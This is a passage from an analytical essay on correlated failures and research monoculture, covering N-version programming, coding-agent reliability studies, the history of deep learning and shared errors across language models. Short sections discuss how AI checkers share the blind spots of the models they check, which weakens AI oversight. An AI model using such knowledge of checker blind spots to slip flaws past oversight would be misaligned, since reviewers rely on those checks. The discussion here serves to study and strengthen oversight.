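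Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that a program has a 10 percent chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. A single program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in a thousand. Two programs written separately both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or 100 in a million, because both fail only on the hard ones. That is 100 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

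A larger vote helps on inputs that most programs handle correctly. If each program has a 10 percent chance of failing, a vote of three fails 2.8 percent of the time and a vote of five 0.9 percent. But if 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a vote of three fails 65 percent of the time and a vote of five 68 percent. Adding programs makes the system worse on such inputs because the wrong programs usually outvote the right ones.

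### Programs built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method, A and B, now has its own difficulty for each input, and the chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

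(chance that A fails) × (chance that B fails) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Programs written with the two methods can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method fails 10 percent of the time on its own hardest 1 percent of inputs and never on any others. The number of joint failures depends on how many of those hard inputs the methods share:

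| Share of hard inputs in common | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| A tenth | 10 |
| A hundredth (independence) | 1 |
| None | 0 |

This is the formal case for using different paradigms and not just different suppliers. If several companies all train neural networks on similar data, their products resemble programs from one pool. Under the model, however many companies there are, their products cannot fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A program built by a different method has difficulty with different inputs, so it and one of those products could fail together less often than that.

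The model doesn't guarantee that combining two methods will reduce joint failures. The table shows that the methods need very different weaknesses to do even as well as independent programs, since methods that share a tenth of their hard inputs still fail together ten times as often. The second method may also be worse. If it has the same hard inputs as the first but fails on 40 percent of them instead of 10, the mixed pair fails together on 400 inputs in a million, four times as many as two programs built by the better method. At that failure rate, the mixed pair does better only if the methods share less than a quarter of their hard inputs. Anyone proposing a weaker paradigm as a safeguard therefore needs evidence about where it fails, as well as how often.

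In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that one AI model writes and another checks. The value of the check depends on how often the checker misses the flaws that the writer tends to produce. Ghanem proposes comparing this miss rate with the checker's miss rate on flaws that someone else has planted. If the checker misses 30 percent of the writer's flaws and 10 percent of the planted ones, the writer's flaws get through three times as often as they would if the two models' errors were independent.

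A checker from another company has usually learned from much of the same public code. Ghanem therefore expects more independence from tools that work differently, such as programs that analyse code by fixed rules or write mathematical proofs about it, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover. None of these tools can catch a mistake in the specification if they check the program only against that specification. Ghanem's wider claim is that AI systems that write, defend and attack software will share blind spots across all three jobs, which Ghanem presents as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly.

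### Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming stayed rare partly because it means paying for the same program several times. AI has made extra programs cheap, so researchers are again studying whether they fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They used 23 combinations of agent software and model, including products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked each for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million more.

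More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. That number is so high mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, so some of its failures were bound to coincide with those of others. Among the 13 Pascal programs, fewer than three joint failures would have been expected, but there were 419. The Python programs and the Rust programs also had 419 each.

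Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require the program to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. Ron and colleagues trace much of the overlap to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. That explanation fits a smaller problem with comparing angles, but the circle mistake seems to be simply an error.

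Twenty-one programs failed at least once, which makes 210 possible pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests. In 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different agents, so using a different agent often did not change which tests failed.

| | Students' programs | AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
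| Average failures per program in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed: predicted | 127 | 115 |
| Tests on which two or more failed: observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures for a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The AI-written programs failed less often individually than the students' programs, but voting removed only 66 percent of their failures, compared with 95 percent of the students'. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different random tests and reference programs. The agents' lower failure rate also doesn't mean that they were better than professional programmers. Shape of Code points out that later studies with people found much lower failure rates than the students had.

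Ron and colleagues consider their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting reduced the average from 387 failures to 131, but 218 of those 387 came from one very bad program, and leaving it out would have lowered the average to 173 without any voting. Their figures are consistent with 18 programs all failing the same 419 tests. On those tests, voting reduced the average number of failures only from about 157 to 131, because nearly a third of possible trios include at least two of these programs.

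More testing might have worked better than voting. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, but less than a 2 percent chance of passing 10,000. Checking that many results takes a trusted reference program, which most projects don't have. Without one, engineers could run the versions against each other before choosing one, and investigate wherever they disagree. This would have exposed the circle mistake, since most of the 48 programs did not contain it. Diversity would then help engineers find the fault during development, and only one program would need to run afterwards.

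### Votes across 224 problems

Results from one specification can't show how common such overlaps are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models each write programs in five programming languages for 224 programming contest problems. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A vote counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

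On average a single program was correct 88 percent of the time, a vote of three 90 percent and a vote of five 91 percent. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with what independent failures would have allowed. A vote of five achieved 44 percent of the possible gain, which implies that independent programs would have been correct about 95 percent of the time. The source of the programs made a considerable difference:

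| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, all from one model | Share of possible gain, from two or more models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing programming languages helped less, and varying the instructions, even to request unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. The best pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69 percent of the possible gain in votes of five. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but even this pair did not reach independence.

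Some of the apparent variety was also superficial. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, where a backup would be most useful.

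A buyer would have done best to use the strongest model alone, without a vote. GPT-OSS by itself was correct 98 percent of the time, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, was correct 97 percent of the time. Ron and colleagues' results also support relying on the best supplier, since none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests failed afterwards. In both studies, though, identifying the best supplier took extensive testing.

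Nogueira and colleagues tested models well behind the best of 2026, so the failures of newer models may overlap less or more. In their study, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but Ghanem cites research on language models' answers in which errors became more alike as models improved.

Both studies used only programs written by language models, so neither could measure what a different method would add. Programs written by people may fail on different inputs, and running the students' 27 programs and the 48 AI-written ones on the same million tests would be a direct check.

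## Deep learning, from minority approach to dominant one

All the AI-written programs in those two studies came from language models, which use deep learning. Neural networks were a neglected alternative to symbolic AI, the dominant paradigm, until the late 1980s. Klinger and colleagues cite the comeback of neural networks as a reason to value research outside the mainstream.

### Neural networks before 2004

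In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple images. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights when it makes a mistake.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that a perceptron cannot solve some very simple problems. Suppose a perceptron with weights a and b and threshold t has to answer yes only when exactly one of two switches is on. Either switch on its own must produce a yes, so a and b must both be greater than t. When both switches are off, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so t cannot be negative. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both switches are on.

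A hidden layer, one between the input and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit can detect whether at least one switch is on, and another can detect whether both are. The output is yes if only the first unit is active. In 1969, though, there was no widely known way to train a network with hidden layers.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI that draws on 45 interviews, reports that the book badly damaged Rosenblatt's career and that Minsky felt threatened by the publicity Rosenblatt was getting. Minsky's side also had the advantage in funding. In 1963 the defence research agency now called DARPA, the main American funder of AI research, gave MIT $2.2 million (more than $20 million in 2023 dollars), and much of this went to Minsky. For the next three decades, leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two to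 three million dollars a year with few conditions, mostly for symbolic AI. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, recalled that the same small group also helped the agency plan its research.

Interest in neural networks revived in 1986 and 1987, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators showed how to train hidden layers using backpropagation, a method others had found earlier. The method measures the error at the network's output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error.

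Symbolic AI was struggling at the same time. People had to write each rule of an expert system by hand, and one missing rule could produce an absurd answer. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule linking such diseases to a patient's sex. By the end of the 1980s, many AI companies had closed and much of the funding was gone.

DARPA wanted proof of progress before it spent more. Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed a speech recognition contest. Each team would run its system on previously unseen recordings, the team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won clearly.

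The winning technique, the hidden Markov model, dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". So when the dominant approach failed, researchers already had a substitute for at least one important task, though it was not a neural network.

Several statistical methods then shared the field for about 25 years. Neural networks were among them, and in 1989 Yann LeCun built LeNet, a network that read handwritten digits. But training was slow and could end in a poor solution, so researchers had to adjust the settings and start again. By the early 2000s most of them preferred methods that were easier to train and had firmer mathematical foundations.

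### A small programme in Canada

Geoffrey Hinton, who had been part of the 1980s revival, moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, quotes him as saying that its fellowship offer was part of the reason. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, reports that CIFAR and Canada's research council for science and engineering supported Hinton's work while most of the field doubted it.

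In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun and Andrew Ng were early members. The programme's first summer school, held in Toronto in 2005, had 28 participants, and its successors have trained more than 2,700 people. According to Toronto Life, there was a group of about ten students in Hinton's lab at a time when jobs and funding in AI were scarce. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, told the magazine that they felt like outsiders with a rare insight.

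This is CIFAR's account of its own success, and CIFAR was never the only supporter of neural network research. Researchers in American universities and company laboratories also worked on neural networks. The programme added regular contact between people in several countries, which fits Kortum's guess that battery research had too few people learning from each other.

### The hardware lottery

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. By Koch and Peterson's account, AlexNet had almost the same architecture as LeNet, a network from 23 years earlier. The main difference was size. LeNet had about 10,000 adjustable connections, and AlexNet had 60 million.

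ImageNet and the graphics processing unit (GPU) made that possible. ImageNet was a collection of 1.3 million photographs that online workers had labelled for very low pay. No academic group had been able to afford so many labels before. The GPU was a chip that manufacturers had developed for video games. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of these multiplications do not depend on each other's results, so a GPU can do many at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Ng and some students showed in 2007 that GPUs made training much faster.

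The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) illustrates the difference with two systems that did the same job. Google built one in 2012 with 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later another team needed only two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software that happen to be available, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, then won it when graphics processors developed for video games turned out to suit them. Electric cars benefited similarly from batteries developed for portable electronics.

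Some funders tried to build special computers for AI earlier. Japan launched a ten-year project, the Fifth Generation, in the 1980s, and DARPA responded with a programme worth $1 billion. Hooker counts the Fifth Generation among the failures, along with the Connection Machine, an American computer with thousands of simple processors. More money for AI hardware therefore might not have brought deep learning forward by much, since funders could have spent it on the wrong machine.

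The hardware lottery also doesn't imply that deep learning was a worse idea that got lucky. Koch and Peterson write that other methods could not take advantage of GPUs and large datasets to the same extent. Improving with more computing power is a strength when computing power keeps getting cheaper. To show that luck decided the outcome, someone would have to know how well the losing methods would perform on chips that suited them, which nobody has built.

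Since 2012 manufacturers have designed chips specifically for deep learning, a clearer case of increasing returns than the reactors. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes current chips as extremely good at multiplying matrices and says an idea that needs other kinds of computation is a long shot at best. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design that runs poorly on the usual chips. Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner whose earlier work had suited the available chips, helped to propose it in 2017.

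*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion. A standard language model writes a passage one piece at a time, while a text diffusion model starts with noise and refines the whole passage in several steps. If chipmakers tune their products to transformers, text diffusion could fall behind even if it would have been better in the long run.

Capsule networks and text diffusion are both deep learning, so these examples concern diversity of architecture. Most symbolic programs, by contrast, run on ordinary processors, which are still widely available, so they are not held back by a lack of suitable hardware. But they gain little from the money that companies now spend on AI chips, and that alone can widen the gap between symbolic AI and deep learning.

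### What the comeback proves

The history of neural networks is good evidence that a neglected approach can prove extremely valuable and that experts can be wrong about it for a long time. It also suggests that keeping an approach alive can take few resources. The ideas behind AlexNet were in print by 1989, and a published algorithm needs no upkeep. But the skill of getting a network to train could have been lost, because people mostly learned it from each other. Seed companies had kept similar practical knowledge before the corn blight.

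Still, an approach that has been kept alive may not be ready when it is needed. Symbolic AI's expert systems failed in the late 1980s, and neural networks could not take over until about 2012, almost 25 years later. The delay ended because of chips and data that the researchers in Toronto hadn't produced.

Acemoglu's warning about hindsight applies here, since people tell the story of neural networks because neural networks won. Klinger and colleagues open with a remark by Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher at MIT, who said that backpropagation had for decades been "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything". Tenenbaum hoped that his own work might have the same luck, perhaps in another couple of decades. Most people who hope for this for their unpopular ideas will be disappointed.

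There is no good estimate of how many neglected approaches pay off, but there is one for smaller research topics. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked 223 topics that had at least ten papers each at five leading AI conferences in 2022. Only 30 (13 percent) tripled their yearly number of papers at some point in the next three years. A screening rule that looked for new, fast-growing topics at several conferences did twice as well as chance, but only 19 of its 71 picks tripled.

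The rule also missed 11 of the 30 successes. It missed interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because it required a topic to be recent. Neural networks would have failed the same requirement in 2010, when the idea was already fifty years old. These figures can't be applied to whole paradigms, which have much longer histories than three years, but they make it hard to believe that a funder could reliably back the right outsider.

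Variety alone didn't produce much progress in early AI either. Koch and Peterson describe the field from the 1950s to the 1980s as a collection of rival schools, each with its own idea of what intelligence was. John McCarthy at Stanford thought it rested on formal logic, Minsky thought it came from many simple modules working together, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon thought computers should imitate human problem-solving. The schools had no agreed way to find out who was right, so each carried on by itself.

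### Ranking by score

DARPA's speech contest supplied the missing test, and the idea spread. Researchers now call such a contest a benchmark. It consists of a task, a shared dataset and a rule for scoring the results. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks explain both why AI advanced so fast and why it narrowed.

Benchmarks speed up research because they can settle in a day an argument that had gone on for years. Newcomers know what to aim for, and funders can tell whether their money is producing results. Over time, achieving the best score on a benchmark became nearly a requirement for publishing at the main machine learning conferences.

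This also changed which ideas were worth a researcher's time. If a paper needs the best score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method. A different approach may take years to develop and will probably score worse at first, even if it has more potential.

Benchmarks usually reward only accuracy. In the early years of machine learning, papers often included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples. Later papers mostly replaced it with a table of final scores. Suppose one method is 90 percent accurate after a thousand examples and 92 percent after a million, while another goes from 60 to 97 percent. The graph would show that both are useful, the first for a small hospital with a thousand records, for example. A table of results after a million examples would show only that the second is more accurate. Klinger and colleagues therefore suggest new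 benchmarks that measure what the alternatives are good at.

Koch and Peterson recognise that benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, since the field had them for 25 years before deep learning took over. While data and computing power were scarce, several methods were about equally accurate, and each had periods of popularity. That balance ended when deep learning kept improving as its models got bigger. Companies with a lot of data and computers then had little reason to pursue other methods. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

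Their quantitative evidence comes from 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords associated with five approaches and estimated how many papers were published on each approach each year. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

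Koch and Peterson treat flat output in a fast-growing field as a decline. The other methods did lose share of attention, but about as many papers on them were published in 2018 as before the boom. The timing also doesn't show that benchmarks caused the shift. Researchers may have moved to deep learning in 2013 because it had just beaten everything else by a wide margin, and they might have done so without any ranking system, only more slowly.

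In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy, because its users could not explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that giving up more effective methods just because nobody understands them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This is a fair defence of deep learning, but the same criticism applies to anyone who works on an idea mainly because it suits current chips and benchmarks.

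*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the dominance of language models slows AI down, because progress is fastest when researchers explore more kinds of solution. The history above mostly suggests the opposite, since AI progressed slowly when it had many schools and fastest after it settled on one approach. More variety might have made it faster still, but nobody has shown that. Resilience is the better argument for diversity here because it doesn't depend on the dominant approach being slow.

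### Measuring diversity in 1.84 million papers

Klinger and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure whether AI research has become narrower. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share their work before or instead of publishing it in a journal. The researchers took the just under 89,000 papers in four AI categories, then added papers from other categories that used typical AI vocabulary unusually often.

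A topic model, which is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, sorted the papers' summaries into 750 topics. After removing 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret, they measured diversity in three ways:

- The balance measure looks at how evenly papers are spread over the topics.
- The Rao-Stirling measure also counts how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results.
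- The Weitzman measure joins the most similar topics first, then joins the resulting groups until all the topics are connected, and adds up the distance at each step. It ignores how many papers each topic has.

An invented field with three topics (deep learning, statistical methods and logic) shows how much the choice matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, deep learning and statistical methods are 0.4 apart, and logic is 0.8 from both. In a balanced version of the field, the three topics have 40, 30 and 30 percent of the papers, respectively. In a concentrated version, deep learning has 90 percent and the others have 5 percent each.

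| Measure | Balanced field | Concentrated field |
|---|---|---|
| Balance (chance that two random papers differ in topic) | 66% | 18.5% |
| Rao-Stirling | 0.216 | 0.056 |
| Weitzman | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first two measures fall by about three-quarters. The Weitzman measure stays at 1.2 because all three topics still exist. That total is 0.4 for joining deep learning with statistical methods plus 0.8 for adding logic.

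On arXiv, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stayed flat from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose and levelled off earlier, except in one version where it kept rising until a drop in 2020, which may only reflect the incomplete data for that year. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another topic model and an equal number of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and levelling off, with a decline at the end in some versions.

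So the evidence for a narrowing is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. By most of these measures, AI research in 2020 was still more diverse than in 2012, although its diversity had stopped increasing.

The bigger difficulty is that papers on different topics can use the same method. A paper on finding tumours in scans and a paper on translating Chinese may both use deep learning. When deep learning spread into medicine, language and robotics, it could have raised the diversity of topics while reducing the diversity of methods. Diversity of methods matters much more for the resilience argument, since a defect in deep learning could affect all of those applications.

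Topics from arXiv's general AI category, which leans towards symbolic techniques, lost ground to topics in language and computer vision. Statistical methods other than deep learning also declined slightly from the mid-2010s.

These are shares of a rapidly growing total, with 94 percent of the AI papers in the collection published after 2012. An approach whose share fell from 20 percent before then to 5 percent afterwards would still have almost four times as many papers in the second period. Some of this growth only reflects more scientists using arXiv. Even so, a falling share can hide a stable or growing group of researchers, and a backup technology depends on that group, not on its share of the field. Klinger and colleagues mention a "minimum viable threshold" below which a research topic cannot keep going, and suggest estimating it for AI.

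They also admit that some diversity may be "dysfunctional". Academics may stay with an older method out of habit, or because they lack the skills or computers for a newer one. Such research makes a field look more varied without giving anyone a useful alternative. This concession goes further than the one in the OECD essay, which was that concentration may simply be efficient.

### Companies and universities

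The same study compared papers with at least one author from a company to papers with none. In random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, published after 2015, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendations and advertising, and hardware for deep learning. They did less work on symbolic methods, health and ethics.

The result is less firm for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues examined 188 that had published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each one published. On the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, companies were narrower in all 12 versions of the calculation, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, the universities that collaborate most with companies.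 Smaller institutions may therefore be doing much to keep other approaches going.

Companies took part in only about a tenth of AI research, but papers with a company author averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest. Company papers still had about twice as many citations after adjusting for year, topics and the number of institutions involved. A citation doesn't show that a paper changed the direction of anyone's research, and Klinger and colleagues say they cannot prove that companies narrowed the field.

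Companies also have more money. Koch and Peterson report that the American government spent just over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Klinger and colleagues see three obstacles for any government that wants to support alternatives. First, its budget may be too small, compared with what companies spend, to make a difference. Second, it will be tempted to back whatever already works, especially if it thinks it is in a race with other countries. Third, applicants know better than officials whether their research is really different, so some will exaggerate to get a grant.

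### The rise of language models

Klinger and colleagues' data end in 2020, before language models became the centre of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences, with coverage up to 2025. They extracted keywords from each paper's title and, where available, its authors' keyword list. The number of papers per year grew from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025.

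| Topic | Papers in an earlier year | Share that year | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Under 340 (2022) | Under 4% | 3,720 | 19% |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 1.5% | 2,101 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 5.6% | 1,202 | 6.1% |

Diffusion models mostly generate images and video. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was the leading topic until language models overtook it in 2024. Even so, the number of papers on it grew almost ninefold between 2017 and 2025, and its share of the total rose slightly.

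Reinforcement learning has survived, but not very independently, because developers now use it to train language models. Khanbayov and Kurban think this may be why research on it grew faster in 2024 and 2025. Some of the reinforcement learning papers from those years are therefore about language models.

The concentration is strongest at ACL, the main conference on language. The number of papers there with the keyword "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Machine translation, once one of the conference's central subjects, peaked at 64 papers in 2019. The number of papers on several traditional problems, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to, has levelled off or fallen. Much of this is probably healthy, since there is less reason to keep a research community for a task if one system can now do it along with many others. But the people who know other ways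 to do the task will gradually leave the field.

Almost everything that Khanbayov and Kurban rank near the top belongs to deep learning, so their study shows competition within one paradigm and offers little evidence about the others. Even within deep learning, rival architectures account for few papers. State space models, which process long texts with less computation than transformers do, appeared as a keyword in 42 papers in 2025, or about 0.2 percent.

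Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, found a similar pattern in more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Topics related to language models grew exponentially, while machine translation and methods for analysing networks of connected data stayed flat or declined. Their counts for 2025 look incomplete, which could exaggerate the declines. They count 7,269 papers that year at a group of five conferences, while Khanbayov and Kurban count 12,391 at just three of the five.

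The vocabulary of scientific papers suggests that the narrowing began well before language models became popular. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from the same discipline, with less overlap counting as greater distance. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science, it fell at an almost constant rate throughout the decade, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute this fall to the discipline's increasing focus on deep learning and generative AI.

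This result and the rise in diversity that Klinger and colleagues found up to 2017 can both be true, because their study covers only AI, while this one covers all of computer science, where AI makes up a growing share of papers. If that share rose from 20 to 60 percent, the chance that two randomly chosen papers would both be about AI would rise from 4 to 36 percent. Papers would become more alike on average even if AI itself stayed just as varied.

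Some of the similarity may also come from the papers' format. In the health and life sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of an apparent loss of diversity to standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. Computer science papers have become more standardised too, with the share following one common seven-part outline growing from 1 to 19 percent over the decade.

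## Shared errors and weaknesses among language models

Research papers can become more similar without the systems they describe failing together, so the resilience argument requires evidence about the systems themselves. Several groups have tested whether language models from different companies make the same mistakes. Most found that they do, but researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from shared weaknesses and how much from hard questions.

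### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a mathematical model of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that each decision-maker can gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm, yet all of them can make worse decisions than if nobody had adopted it.

A small hiring example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms are looking for one outstanding applicant among many ordinary ones. Each firm's interviewers recognise that person half the time, independently of the other firm's. An algorithm does so 70 percent of the time, but when it misses the applicant, it misses them for both firms. If both firms make an offer, the applicant picks one at random. Each firm's chance of hiring the applicant is then:

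| | Other firm interviews | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm interviews | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35 percent chance of hiring the applicant, compared with 37.5 percent if both had kept their interviewers.

This happens only if the algorithm is slightly better than the interviewers, which with these numbers means a success rate between 67 and 75 percent. Below that range, one firm does better by interviewing, and above it both firms gain from the algorithm. In every case, though, the applicant is most likely to get a job if one firm uses the algorithm and the other interviews.

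The Living Library's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* quotes Kleinberg and Raghavan's summary, in which they stress that the harm requires no unexpected shock. It therefore differs from the harm in the resilience argument, because it occurs in ordinary use and does not depend on anyone discovering a hidden defect.

Both arguments depend on how far errors overlap. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) gives a formula for when some users should switch to a less accurate model for the good of the whole group. Let r₁ be the average squared error of the better model and r₂ that of the worse one. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two farms that use the same model, σ the covariance between the two models' errors, and λ the weight society gives to errors in the total, as opposed to errors on single farms. If there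 are many farms and all of them use the better model, moving a few to the worse one helps when

λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2 × (ρr₁ − σ))

Suppose r₁ is 1, r₂ is 1.2 and ρ is 0.5. If the two models' errors are unrelated (σ = 0), switching some farms to the second model helps whenever λ is above 0.2. If σ is 0.4, switching helps only when λ is above 1. Once σ reaches 0.5, no value of λ justifies the switch, because the second model makes much the same mistakes as the first and more of them.

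### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face. Two good models will agree on most questions just because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same answer.

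| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the effects were closer in size, at 6.6 points for a shared developer, 7.6 for a shared base architecture and 5 for accuracy.

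One pair of models on HELM came from Google and a company called Writer. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought from both companies would, for most purposes, have had a single model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

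similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both be wrong on 1 percent. If each question has four possible answers, they will choose the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so chance agreement is about 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 88 percent of questions, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, 0.067 / 0.187, or about 0.36. A score of zero would mean no more agreement than chance. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers aren't counted as disagreeing completely.

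The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions.

Newer studies have found overlap in other tasks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that shared error differed by less than one percentage point between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, though it covers only five families, two of which had a single model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models giving live trading advice leaned towards optimism together, even though the researchers asked each one separately. In the coding study by Nogueira and colleagues, however, votes among different models did clearly better than votes among programs from one model, so the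 benefit of mixing models seems to depend on the task.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

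The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had any bias. The human figures come from other studies, so they allow only a rough comparison.

### Models as judges and recruiters

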